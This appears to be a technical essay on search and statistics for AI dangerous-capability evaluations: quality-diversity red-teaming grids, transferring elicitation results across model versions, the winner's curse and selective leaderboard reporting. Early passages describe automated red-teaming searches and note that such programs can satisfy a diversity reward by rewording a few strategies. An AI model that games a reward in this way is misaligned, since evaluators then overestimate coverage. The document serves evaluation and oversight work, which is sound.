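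One answer is to learn the descriptors from data. *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (2021) tests AURORA, which compresses the raw sensor data from each robot trial into a few numbers and uses those as descriptors. *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (2025) explains that AURORA retrains this compression as the examples become more varied, then places every stored example again. *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) found that learned descriptors performed only slightly worse than hand-chosen ones in robot tests.

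An evaluator could compress agents' transcripts in the same way. But the learned descriptors might separate transcripts by length, and a regulator needs results for named hazards. Learned descriptors are more useful for a second grid, to reveal groups of behaviour that the first one missed.

Automatic measures of variety have a related weakness. *PIPETTE* (2026) finds that red-teaming programs can satisfy a reward for diversity by rewording a few strategies. Similarly, when Samvelyan and colleagues removed their similarity filter, the search reused effective prompts across many cells, and a measure of overlap between prompts rose from 0.42 to 0.79. *X-AgentRed* (2026) avoids this problem by counting tools instead of words. It exercised 41.5 percent of the tools available to the agents it tested, compared with 13.9 and 23.7 percent for two earlier systems, but the paper cautions that such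 measures don't show how many distinct causes of failure a search has found.

The judge can also be wrong about whether an example belongs in the grid. In Rainbow Teaming's cybersecurity test, the automatic judge counted every cell as a success for all four models, but human experts agreed on 80 to 94 percent of them. Capability tests are easier to judge because the evaluator already knows which hazard a task belongs to and software can often check whether the agent completed it, though experts still have to grade written biology answers.

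### What a filled cell leaves unknown

An elite is the best example found so far, so its score is a lower limit on what the cell could hold, assuming the score wasn't high by chance. Empty cells are a bigger problem. Shihab and Afrin proved that the share of cells covered can't, by itself, limit how bad the worst remaining cell is. They illustrate this with an artificial grid of 576 cells with known severities, treating each cell the search found as repaired. After the search had covered 96 percent of the grid, the worst remaining cell was still 62 percent as severe as the worst cell at the start.

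A guarantee about the worst case needs an assumption about how fast severity can change. If it can change by at most L per unit of distance, every tested example has a severity of at most ε, and no possible example is further than r from a tested one, then the worst severity is at most

ε + L × r.

An evaluator rarely knows L. Changing two parts of a configuration together can move a score by 42 points, as it did with the planner that never called its solver, and a change that big would make L too large for the limit to be useful.

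Thorough searches also take many tests. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, criticise MAP-Elites for this and suggest using the many features that elites of different cells often share. If most elites in the worked case use a debugger, new configurations for the remaining cells should probably start with one.

A surrogate model, which predicts the scores of untested examples, can also save tests. Sfikas and colleagues describe an earlier method, SAIL, that runs only the examples whose predicted scores have a high upper confidence bound, then fills the grid using the predictions. A surrogate that gives each configuration a single strength, like the simplest item-response models, would predict the same winner in all 48 cells. Letting the strength of each of the 64 configurations vary across the eight hazard areas would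 mean estimating 512 effects from 2,304 runs, or 4.5 runs per effect, so the model would also have to share results between similar configurations.

### When one objective is the better choice

A single objective makes more sense when the decision depends on one hazard. If a developer has already decided on strict biology safeguards and only the cyber result is open, runs in the other seven areas can't change the decision. A single objective also makes more sense when one success above a threshold, in any area, would trigger the same safeguards. The evaluator can then start with the most likely hazard and stop at the first clear result.

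Concentrating the budget on one set of tasks also gives much more reliable results. Successive halving can then start with all 64 configurations and give each finalist 378 runs. Splitting the same budget across a grid of 48 cells leaves eight starting configurations per cell and 14 runs for each finalist.

An evaluator who doesn't yet know which hazard matters can begin with twelve runs in each cell of the grid, for a total of 576 runs and $2,880. If the configuration tested in a cell succeeds 25 percent of the time, there is a 97 percent chance of at least one success in twelve runs. The evaluator can then use the other 1,728 runs for a single-objective search in the few cells that look most serious. An expert still needs to read some transcripts from the cells with no successes, because one broken tool could make a whole hazard area look safe.

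## Reusing search results from earlier model versions

When a developer releases a new version of a model, the evaluator often has search results from the previous version. Reusing them could save much of the budget, but they can also mislead because current elicitation methods transfer poorly between models, as the AI Security Institute warns.

An evaluator can first test the configurations that did best in earlier searches, or test a small set that did well across several earlier models. The evaluator can also treat old scores as weak evidence about the new model, or fit one surrogate model to the results from every version.

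### Old winners and portfolios

The simplest method is to begin with

first test = configuration with the highest score on the old version

and then search as usual. *Recent Advances in Bayesian Optimization* (2022) calls this meta-initialization. In the worked case, 36 runs of one old winner cost $180, or 1.6 percent of the budget, so little is lost if it fails. It makes sense to retest several of the old leaders, because the highest of 64 noisy scores probably owed something to luck.

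Stoll, Franke and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Across Developer Adjustments*, tested reusing earlier search results on conventional machine-learning models whose developers had changed the code or the available settings. Trying the old best settings first and then searching with TPE reached a given score 1.2 to 2.6 times as fast, on average, as TPE from scratch. The gain was largest when the old search had been thorough and the target score was easy to reach. Keeping every old setting at its old best value and searching only the newly added ones often failed, even with ten times the budget, to reach scores that TPE reached from scratch.

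A portfolio is a short list of configurations chosen to cover for each other's weaknesses. *Auto-PyTorch Tabular* (2020) builds one by collecting the winners from many past datasets and testing each winner on all of them. For an evaluator, each earlier model takes the place of a dataset. The method then adds one configuration at a time, always the one that most reduces

average over earlier models of (best score on that model − best score by any configuration in the portfolio).

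The paper uses a relative version of this shortfall, but percentage points show how it works:

| Configuration | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| W | 38% | 36% | 20% |
| X | 36% | 35% | 20% |
| Y | 15% | 18% | 40% |

W goes in first and leaves an average shortfall of 6.7 points. Adding Y reduces that to zero, even though Y has the lowest average score, whereas adding X wouldn't reduce it. Y will be useful if the new model resembles model 3.

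An older approach started the search with the configurations that had performed best on the most similar past datasets. *Auto-Sklearn 2.0* (2020) replaced it with a portfolio, which doesn't require a description of the new dataset. Portfolios still assume that the past cases represent the new one. Filling in the table of past results also requires running the earlier models, which the developer may have withdrawn.

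### Old scores as a discounted prior

Statisticians who run clinical trials often want to use results from an earlier trial without trusting them fully. One tool for this is the power prior, which *Bayesian methods in clinical trials* defines as

prior for p ∝ (likelihood of the old data)ʷ × initial prior,

where p is the success rate and the weight w lies between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 ignores the old data, and a weight of 1 treats old and new runs alike. With pass-or-fail data and a uniform initial prior, as in *Handling Poor Accrual in Pediatric Trials*, the estimate after the new runs is

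(1 + w × old successes + new successes) / (2 + w × old runs + new runs).

Suppose a configuration succeeded in 20 of 40 runs on the old model and 2 of 12 on the new one. At a weight of one quarter, the old result counts as 5 successes in 10 runs, and the estimate is

(1 + 5 + 2) / (2 + 10 + 12) = 8/24, or 33 percent.

Without the old data it is 3/14, or 21 percent.

Which estimate is better depends on whether the two models behave alike. If the true success rate is still 50 percent, the old data reduce the typical error after 12 new runs from 12 percentage points to 7. If the rate has fallen to 10 percent, they increase that error from 9 points to 20. More runs reduce this error only slowly. After 36 new runs at the 10 percent rate, the estimate that includes the old data would still be about 20 percent.

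*Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* reports that the main criticism of the power prior is that the weight is hard to choose. In the example, a weight of 1 would raise the estimate to 43 percent. One remedy is to treat the weight as another unknown and estimate it from the data, but a dozen runs contain little information about it.

No automatic rule can fully solve this problem. In *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data*, Yang, Tan and Cheung (2025) studied searches that must identify the best arm with a set level of confidence. They proved that without a limit on how far average scores may have shifted, any method that benefits when the old data is good must sometimes need more runs than a method that ignores old data.

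Their algorithm, LUCB-H, therefore asks the user for a limit V on the shift. It computes one confidence interval from the new runs alone and another from old and new runs together, which it widens by

V × old runs / (old runs + new runs).

It then uses the tighter bounds. In simulations with five arms, LUCB-H needed far fewer new runs when the old data were helpful and about as many as usual when they were misleading. The simulations supplied correct limits, but an evaluator would have to guess them.

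The guess has to be good. For a configuration whose success rate hasn't changed, Yang and colleagues' guarantee counts old runs only when V is less than a quarter of the configuration's gap. In the worked case, V must be below 5 points for configurations that trail by 20 and below 1.25 points for those that trail by 5. Old results can therefore help rule out weak configurations but are much less useful for choosing among the leaders.

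### One surrogate across versions

A discounted prior treats each configuration separately. A multi-task Gaussian process also shares results between similar configurations, using the covariance

Cov(score of x on version t, score of x′ on version t′) = B(t, t′) × k(x, x′).

Here k is the usual kernel over configurations, and B measures how closely the versions agree. Dividing B(t, t′) by the square root of B(t, t) × B(t′, t′) gives the correlation ρ between versions t and t′.

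Take configuration A from the earlier Gaussian-process example, which scored 40 percent in 40 runs when the average was 20, and suppose those runs were on the old model. If ρ is 0.8 and both versions have the same average, the prediction for A on the new model is

0.20 + 0.20 × (0.8 × 0.01) / 0.016 = 0.30.

If ρ is zero, the prediction stays at 20 percent. If the search wrongly estimates ρ as −0.8, the prediction falls to 10 percent, and the search will avoid the old winner.

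This kind of error is common with little data. In *Pitfalls and Remedies for Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization*, Hvarfner, Daulton and colleagues (2026) used mathematical test functions with a true correlation of 0.8. With eight tests on the new task, none of them at points used before, the average estimate on one function was 0.11, and at least one correlation had the wrong sign in 70 percent of searches. When all eight tests repeated old points, the average estimate rose to 0.62, and the share of searches with a wrong sign fell to 10 percent. Each figure comes from only ten searches. The search didn't consistently find better solutions when it repeated old points, because it explored less of the space.

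In a separate set of tests, the standard multi-task model did worse on most functions than a search that ignored the old data, even though each old task was a rescaled version of the new one. Hvarfner and colleagues recommend estimating a separate average and scale for each version as part of the multi-task model, and not allowing negative correlations. With these changes, the method matched the search that ignored the old data on the simpler functions but not on the harder ones. A separate average matters for an evaluator because a newer model may score higher with every configuration.

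Feurer, Letham and Bakshy (2018), in *Scalable Meta-Learning for Bayesian Optimization*, avoid estimating a correlation. They fit a separate surrogate fᵢ to each version, including the new one, and predict

f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ(x).

The weights depend on how well each surrogate ranks the configurations already tested on the new model. The method takes many random draws from each surrogate and counts the pairs of configurations that each draw puts in the wrong order. The weight wᵢ is the share of draws in which surrogate i makes the fewest mistakes. The new model's own surrogate predicts each score with that score left out of its training data, since it would otherwise have an unfair advantage.

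When there are many old surrogates, one of them may rank a few configurations correctly by luck. A random ranking of five configurations has a 1 in 120 chance of being correct, but the chance that at least one of 200 random rankings is correct exceeds 80 percent. The method therefore drops any old surrogate whose median number of ranking mistakes is above the 95th percentile for the new model's own surrogate.

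*Scalable Meta-Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2023) also combines old surrogates, but adds a term for whatever they can't explain:

new score = Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ(x) + residual(x).

The residual lets the search learn that a configuration has started to work on the new model even though every old surrogate predicts failure.

With enough past searches, an evaluator could instead learn the prior itself. Iwata and Otsuka (2019), in *Efficient Transfer Bayesian Optimization with Auxiliary Information*, use

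f ~ GP(m(x, z), k(x, z; x′, z′)),

where z describes the task, and neural networks trained on past tasks supply the mean m and help define the kernel k. This predicts scores before any new run. However, Hvarfner and colleagues say that pre-training methods of this kind need 10 to 100 times as much past data. They describe one as designed for about 24 tasks with hundreds of tests each, and an evaluator with results from three or four earlier models has nowhere near that.

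### Whether rankings persist

All four methods depend on good configurations staying good from one model version to the next. Few studies compare successive versions of a model under the same configurations, and those that do use harmless tasks.

*OpenDataArena* (2025) ranked the same fine-tuning datasets on Qwen2.5 and on its successor, Qwen3. The rank correlation between the two models was 0.90 for mathematics, 0.35 for science, 0.28 for code and −0.32 for general instruction-following. A recipe search on Qwen2.5 would therefore have been a good guide to Qwen3 in mathematics but a poor one in the other three domains. According to *OpenDataArena*, the last correlation was negative probably because Qwen3 had already learned the material in the general datasets.

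Differences in size within one generation may matter less. Hvarfner and colleagues jointly modeled real scores from fine-tuning Qwen2.5 on different data mixtures. They estimated a correlation of 0.94 between the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions, and 0.48 between the 0.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions.

*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested how well four models followed banking conduct rules with five scaffolds, using 156 cases for each combination. The choice of scaffold made a significant difference for DeepSeek V4 Flash (p = 0.003) but no detectable difference for V4.1 Flash (p = 0.92). These results don't prove that the two versions differ, and a test for differences among all four models gave p = 0.07.

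The gap between scaffolds may also be shrinking. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected published scores on the SWE-bench coding benchmark, which ranged from 33.6 to 53.6 percent across scaffolds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only from 73.2 to 77.6 percent for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. This is weak evidence because the Opus range covers fewer scaffolds and mixes two models.

Rankings seem more likely to persist within a developer's model family. On the harder GAIA questions, Starace found that the planner, actor and rater scaffold beat ReAct by 19 to 28 points for all three Claude models, excluding runs spoiled by the software fault. The advantage was 2 points for GPT-5.5 and 6 for Gemini, which could be chance. The different tools may explain part of this gap.

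Models in the same family can still give different results, however. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested four scaffolds with three models on simulated retail customer service. ReAct was the worst for all three, but a scaffold with worked examples tied for best on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and was second-worst on Claude Haiku 4.5. Each score came from one attempt at each of 15 tasks, so a single task changed it by almost 7 points. Liu's component study also gave different results for two sizes of Llama.

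*Workerville* (2026) reports more encouraging results, though it measured unsafe actions rather than capability. Six models' rankings of the same 16 configurations all agreed to some extent, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.99 for unauthorised disclosure and 0.30 to 0.90 for another kind of violation.

Prompts transfer less reliably. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites 2024 studies in which models agreed only weakly on which prompts were best, and in which the best templates didn't transfer even within a family. More recent tests moved optimized prompts between models:

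- In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), accuracy on chess puzzles rose in 31 of 49 transfers and fell in 16. One prompt from a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5 to 17.6 percent, more than any prompt optimized for that model did.
- In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), transferred prompts changed accuracy on a language-inference test by −1.4 percent on average.
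- In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts written for DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 as well, but generally by less, and a few did worse than the starting prompt.

An old prompt is therefore worth including as a candidate, but its old score is poor evidence of its new one.

Some of this disagreement is noise. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top prompt often changed when the same model was tested again. In the worked case, even if all 64 true success rates stayed the same, two sets of scores from 36 runs each would have a correlation of only about 0.48. An evaluator who measured a correlation of 0.4 between versions would have no reason to think the ranking had changed.

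### Detecting negative transfer

Negative transfer occurs when old results make the new search worse than starting from scratch. A few runs of old configurations on the new model can reveal it. In the example, if the new model had the same success rate as the old one, 2 or fewer successes in 12 would occur only about 3 percent of the time, even allowing for uncertainty in the old result. A result that low is a good reason to give that configuration's old score less weight.

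Rerunning several configurations can test whether the ranking as a whole still holds. The evaluator could run four of the old leaders and four of the old weak configurations 12 times each, for 96 runs and $480. If the leaders still succeed 25 percent of the time and the weak ones 10 percent, the leaders will score higher as a group about 97 percent of the time. If the old ranking has become meaningless, the leaders will still score higher about half the time. The evaluator should therefore treat a lower score for the leaders as a strong warning, and a higher one as only mild reassurance.

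The evaluator can also fit one surrogate with the old data and one without, then compare how well they predict held-out new scores. If including the old data makes the predictions worse, the evaluator should drop the old data.

### Keeping room for what has just begun to work

Testing only old winners would pass these checks and could still miss the best configuration. A technique may need an ability that the old model lacked, such as recognising its own mistakes, and so score zero until a new version can use it. Suppose configuration Z never succeeded in 40 runs on the old model but succeeds in 4 of 12 on the new one. With the same weight of one quarter, the estimates are:

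| Configuration | Old model | New model | Estimate with old data | Estimate without |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Old winner | 20 of 40 | 2 of 12 | 33% | 21% |
| Z | 0 of 40 | 4 of 12 | 21% | 36% |

The old data reverse the order. An evaluator who retested only old winners would never have run Z on the new model at all.

Part of the budget therefore has to go to configurations without a good record. When developers add new values to a setting, one of Stoll and colleagues' methods tries them in proportion to their share of the enlarged range. If 16 of the 64 configurations in the worked case are new, they would get a quarter of the budget, or 576 runs. A larger share makes sense if the new version gained an ability that those configurations use.

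The other 48 configurations might consist of eight old leaders and 40 that did badly. Giving each leader 36 runs and each weak configuration 12 takes 768 runs. If one of the weak configurations now succeeds 30 percent of the time, it has a 75 percent chance of at least three successes in 12 runs. If the other 39 still succeed 10 percent of the time, about four of them would also reach three by luck. Bringing these five configurations up to 36 runs each takes another 120 runs, which leaves 840, or 210 for each of four finalists. The evaluator should choose the finalists on their new scores alone.

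## Reporting what an adaptive search found

Once the search has picked a configuration, the evaluator has to report how well it performs. The selected configuration's score from the search is a poor estimate because it is too high on average. The scores of configurations dropped during the search tend to be too low.

### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose all 64 configurations in the worked case truly succeed 30 percent of the time and each gets 36 runs. Each measured score has a standard error of 7.6 percentage points. The highest of 64 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will read about

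0.30 + 2.34 × 0.076 = 0.48.

The extra 18 points are luck, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) explains that this effect also invalidates the usual confidence interval, which assumes that the evaluator chose the configuration before seeing any scores. Here the usual 95 percent interval runs from 33 to 63 percent and excludes the true rate. Such an interval contains the true rate only if none of the 64 scores is more than 1.96 standard errors too high, which happens 0.975⁶⁴, or 20 percent, of the time.

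The curse is weaker when some configurations really are better. With the true rates assumed earlier (one configuration at 30 percent, three at 25, twenty at 20 and forty at 10) and 36 runs per configuration, the winner's observed rate will average about 36.5 percent and its true rate about 24 percent. The true rate is that low because a lucky configuration from the 20 percent group often wins.

Successive halving also weakens the winner's curse, because its finalists get 378 runs each. If all 64 configurations truly succeed 30 percent of the time, the winner's measured success rate will be roughly 34 percent. The evaluator can reduce the error further without more runs by counting only the 192 runs each finalist had in the last round. Those runs played no part in the earlier cuts, so the only remaining bias comes from choosing between two configurations, which adds less than 2 points to the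 winner's measured rate.

### Why abandoned configurations look too weak

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that a search that favours high-scoring configurations makes each one's average score too low in expectation. This happens because a configuration with unlucky early scores gets few or no further runs, so its average stays low, while one with lucky early scores gets more runs, which pull its average back towards its true value.

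In their smallest example, the search runs two configurations once each and gives a third run to whichever scored higher, with ties going to the first. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the true success rates, the errors in the two averages are

−½ μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂ and −½ μ₂(1 − μ₂)(1 − μ₁).

When both true rates are 30 percent, the averages are 3 and 7 percentage points too low. Successive halving can produce larger errors. If all 64 configurations have a true success rate of 30 percent, the 32 that it drops after six runs each will show an average success rate of only about 15 percent.

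This is consistent with the winner's curse. Nie and colleagues' result concerns an option named in advance, such as configuration 17, averaged over every way the search could go. The winner varies between searches, and in each search it is likely to be a configuration with a lucky score.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, separate the causes. Running high scorers more often lowers the averages, while stopping on a good result and choosing the highest scorer both raise them. For an option named in advance, the bias is

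−Cov(average score, number of runs) / expected number of runs.

They proved that the observed average of the option recommended by lil'UCB, a fixed-confidence relative of UCB-E, is always biased upward. They call the title of Nie and colleagues' paper misleading because practitioners might take it to mean that a winner's score is conservative.

Stopping at the first success can badly distort a score. If a configuration succeeds 2 percent of the time, Shin and colleagues' formula gives an expected measured rate of 8 percent under this stopping rule. An evaluator who needs the rate can continue to the third success and report 2/(number of runs − 1), an unbiased estimate of it. On average, that takes 150 runs and costs $750.

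Andrews, Bowen and colleagues (2022), in *Inference for Losers*, point out that high-ranked scores in league tables are too high and low-ranked ones too low. A report that compares the winner with the rest will therefore exaggerate how much the configuration matters.

### Private testing on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by public vote. A user enters a prompt, compares answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site converts these votes into ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers had tested many unreleased versions of their models there and could choose to publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

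Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names to see how much luck could contribute to its score. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the site, answered in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the gap between their scores is ordinary noise. That is right, but a developer who publishes only the higher score still benefits from the noise. If the margin of about 21 points on each rating is a 95 percent margin, publishing the better of two identical copies raises the published score by 6 points on average, and publishing the best of 27 raises it by about 20.

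The size of the effect in practice is disputed. Singh and colleagues report in their summary that testing ten versions gained about 100 points in a simulation, but in their main text they report about 50 points for 20 versions. LMArena objects that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary, and estimates the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. LMArena's figure appears to count only luck, whereas the simulation also includes real differences between versions. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since LMArena runs the site and several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on it.

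Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) still allows private tests of several versions, but labels a released model's score preliminary until enough new votes arrive. If the old votes still count, new ones reduce the error due to luck but don't eliminate it. For example, if a score based on 3,000 old votes is off by 11 points, adding 2,000 new votes would reduce the error to about 7 points.

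In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a developer may prefer a low score because a high one could delay a release. Selective reporting would then mean publishing the score of a weak configuration or leaving out the score of a strong one. Publishing every score guards against that too.

### Fresh runs and held-out tasks

The most reliable remedy is to run the chosen configuration again and report only the new results. In the worked case, about 323 independent new runs would measure a 30 percent success rate to within 5 percentage points. They would cost $1,615, or 14 percent of the budget.

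Rerunning the chosen configuration on the search tasks removes the luck of individual runs, but the configuration may also happen to suit those particular tasks. Held-out tasks address both problems, which is why Luo and colleagues scored EvalAlloc's chosen scaffolds on a separate test set. Adding held-out tasks helps more than repeating attempts at the same tasks. Six attempts at each of 50 tasks make 300 runs, but if attempts at the same task correlate at 0.6, they carry only as much information as 300/(1 + 5 × 0.6), or 75, independent runs.

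Nie and colleagues tested a version that takes two samples at every step of the search, one to guide the search and one for the estimate. This removes the bias but halves the data behind each estimate. In simulations with 8 to 40 samples, its mean squared error was 1 to 35 percent higher than that of the ordinary averages. Their other method adjusts for the rule that chose each sample. It reduced the error to between 40 and 99 percent of the original, but it requires random noise in the search's choices and exact knowledge of the rule. An evaluator who mainly needs the winner's score can avoid both by making the new runs at the end.

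Held-out tasks no longer give an unbiased score for the winner once the evaluator uses them to choose it. Suppose five finalists each have a true success rate of 30 percent and get 70 held-out runs. If the evaluator reports the highest score, it will be about 6 percentage points too high on average.

One safeguard is to have someone outside the search team keep the held-out tasks and tell the team only whether a configuration scored above a set level. With five such answers, the search can end in at most 2⁵ = 32 different final choices. An interval wide enough to cover all 32 is valid for whichever one the team picks, and it is about 1.6 times as wide as the usual interval. If the team saw exact scores, the interval might have to allow for far more possible choices.

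### Corrections without new runs

Shrinkage pulls each score towards the average of all the configurations:

corrected score = average + B × (score − average),

B = variance of true rates / (variance of true rates + variance from noise).

The evaluator can estimate B by subtracting the expected noise from the observed variance of the scores. In the worked case with mixed true rates, the average is 14 percent and B is 0.48 after 36 runs each. A winning score of 36.5 percent shrinks to 25 percent, close to the winner's average true rate of 24 percent.

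Shrinkage requires no extra runs but can understate an exceptional configuration's success rate. Suppose one configuration's true success rate is 60 percent and the other 63 have true rates of 10 percent. B is then 0.6, and a measured 60 percent shrinks to 40 percent. That would be a serious underestimate in a dangerous-capability evaluation, so a configuration that scores far above the others should get new runs before anyone shrinks its score.

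Corrected intervals keep the original score but account for the selection. The simplest method makes the intervals for all 64 configurations wide enough that, 95 percent of the time, every interval contains its configuration's true score. The winner's interval is then valid however the evaluator chose the winner. If the winner scores 48 percent with a standard error of 7.6 points, its interval runs from 22 to 74 percent, compared with 33 to 63 percent without the correction.

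*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) instead calculates how likely the winning score was, given that it won. The winner's score can't be lower than the runner-up's, so if scores are normal and independent, the calculation uses only the part of the normal curve above the runner-up's score. The corrected estimate is the true rate that would make the winner, given that it won, equally likely to score above or below its observed score.

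Suppose the winner scores 48 percent. If the runner-up scores 45 percent, the corrected estimate for the winner is about 37 percent. If the runner-up scores 30 percent, the estimate stays at 48 percent, because the winner would probably have won without any luck.

This approach can give extremely wide intervals when several configurations are close in performance. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) cites a proof that the intervals' expected length is infinite. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey therefore also offer a hybrid that combines this approach with intervals that cover all the candidates at once. In simulations, *Valuing Winners* (2026) found the hybrid more stable but too cautious.

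Zrnic and Fithian's zoom correction concentrates on the configurations close to the top. Its interval approaches the usual one as the winner's lead grows. The correction also allows for correlated scores, which matters when all the configurations attempt the same tasks.

These corrections suit a search that gives each configuration a fixed number of runs. Successive halving's averages don't fit the usual normal model, because configurations needed good early results to survive. The intervals from Successive Elimination remain valid here, since they hold for every configuration after any number of runs. For a finalist with 378 runs, such an interval extends 16 points either way. Another 378 independent runs would narrow that to about 5 points, but would cost $1,890.

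### The expected best score at each budget

A single final score doesn't show whether a larger search would have found a better configuration. *Show Your Work* (2019), by Dodge and colleagues, recommends plotting the expected score of the best of n configurations against n. If the curve is still rising at the end, more searching would probably have helped. The paper also shows that the model with the best expected score can change with the budget, so two methods are comparable only at the same budget.

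*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) showed that the original estimate is biased downward. It draws the n configurations with replacement, so it can draw the same one twice. For the four scores in the earlier example (0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9), it puts the expected best of two at 0.56 instead of 0.60. The paper provides an unbiased version.

Noise can also make a search appear to improve performance when it doesn't. If all 64 configurations have a true success rate of 30 percent and each is run 36 times, the curve of expected best scores rises from 30 percent for one configuration to 41 percent for eight and 48 percent for all 64. The curve also assumes that configurations are drawn at random, whereas an adaptive search uses earlier results to choose later ones.

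An evaluator can avoid both problems by recording which configuration the search would recommend at several stages, then testing each one on held-out tasks at the end. Testing three configurations with 100 runs each would cost $1,500. At a 30 percent success rate, each score would have a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, so the tests could detect a large gain late in the search but not a small one.

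### What to register beforehand

An evaluator who chooses the stopping point, the measure of success or the reported configuration after seeing the scores can bias the result without meaning to. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, propose a protocol that has evaluators write down such decisions in advance. It has six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. At the end of the third, the evaluator files a time-stamped document that states:

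- the purpose of the evaluation and what would count as success
- the system under test, the measures and their uncertainty
- the available resources, the constraints and the likely risks
- the chosen methods and the reasons for choosing them
- the planned analysis and the quantities it will estimate
- the timeline and expected outputs

The evaluator can keep the plan private or share it only with a trusted reviewer, which matters when the tasks describe dangerous work. The evaluator may depart from the plan but has to explain each departure in the final report.

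Carro and colleagues say the protocol is poorly suited to purely exploratory work, and much elicitation is exploratory. An evaluator can still register the rules of an adaptive search, even though nobody can predict its choices. In the worked case, the evaluator could register the 64 starting configurations, the six rounds of successive halving, the rules for when experts may add a configuration, and the tasks reserved for the final test. Carro and colleagues apply the protocol to five published studies and one invented case, which shows how to use it but not whether it reduces selective reporting.

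### Two errors in opposite directions

The winner's search score overstates that configuration, but even its true rate may understate what the model can do. With the mixed true rates and 36 runs each, the averages are:

| Quantity | Success rate |
|---|---:|
| Winner's score in the search | 36.5% |
| Winner's true rate | 24% |
| Best of the 64 configurations | 30% |
| Best of all 10,240 configurations | at least 30% |

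Correcting only the first error can lead to the wrong decision. If the danger threshold is 25 percent, the winner will often score below it on an accurate retest, even though another configuration on the list is above it. Retesting several finalists makes this less likely, provided the evaluator reports all their scores and adjusts for the number tested.

A confirmed score is therefore a lower limit on the model's capability. Evidence of how much higher the model could score comes from whether scores were still rising when the search ended and how much of the space the search covered.

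### When the search finds nothing

Suppose a configuration fails all 36 of its runs. Its success rate could still be as high as the p that solves

(1 − p)³⁶ = 0.05,

which is 8 percent at 95 percent confidence. This assumes 36 independent runs on randomly chosen tasks. If the tasks come in families that share a trick, so that 36 runs carry as much information as 14, the limit rises to 19 percent.

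If all 64 configurations fail all 36 of their runs, the 8 percent limit applies to every one of them at once, because any configuration with a higher success rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of failing every run, whatever the others did. The limit no longer applies to all of them at once if some configurations succeed and the evaluator then picks out those that never did. Among 64 configurations that each succeed 8 percent of the time, about three will fail all 36 runs by luck. A limit of 18 percent holds for all the selected configurations at once.

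An adaptive search tests some configurations much more than others, and reporting only the total number of runs hides this difference. For example, if successive halving finds no successes in 2,304 runs, it breaks every tie at random and ends with two finalists that have each failed 378 times, which puts their success rates below 0.8 percent. The 32 configurations dropped in the first round have each failed only six times, which is consistent with a success rate as high as 39 percent.

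The larger question is how many good configurations the search could have missed in the whole space. If the evaluator draws 64 configurations at random and none is good, the share s of good ones satisfies

(1 − s)⁶⁴ ≥ 0.05,

so s is at most 4.6 percent. That still leaves room for about 470 good configurations among the 10,240. The calculation also assumes that testing always recognises a good one. If "good" means succeeding 2 percent of the time, 36 runs miss it nearly half the time, and the limit on s rises to about 9 percent.

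An adaptive search doesn't support such a limit without further assumptions, because it doesn't draw its configurations at random. Suppose every good configuration uses the same one of the five scaffolds. Sixty-four random draws would almost certainly include that scaffold. A search that tests eight configurations at random and then only varies the best of them has a 17 percent chance of never trying it. In that case, the other 56 tests provide no evidence about that scaffold.

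One solution is to reserve some tests for random configurations and analyse them separately. If none of 20 random configurations is good, the share of good ones is below 14 percent with 95 percent confidence, whatever the rest of the search did. This limit covers only the prompts, scaffolds, tools and recipes on the evaluator's list, and a misuser could succeed with a tool that isn't on it.

### What a report should state

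A reader needs the following to judge an adaptive search:

- **The space.** Every setting that could vary, and how the evaluator reduced the possibilities to the configurations tested. In the worked case, that includes why 64 remained out of 10,240.
- **The search.** The algorithm and its settings, the stopping rule, the money and expert hours spent, and any departures from a registered plan.
- **Every configuration tried.** Its number of runs, successes and faulty runs, including configurations that the search dropped early or an expert repaired.
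- **The winner's two scores.** The search score, labelled as such, and the score from new runs, with its interval and the number of held-out tasks.
- **Use of the held-out tasks.** How many configurations the evaluator tested on them, and whether any result changed a later choice.
- **The effect of budget.** Held-out scores for the configurations the search would have recommended at smaller budgets.
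- **Failures.** The highest success rate still consistent with each configuration's runs, and which configurations the evaluator chose at random.
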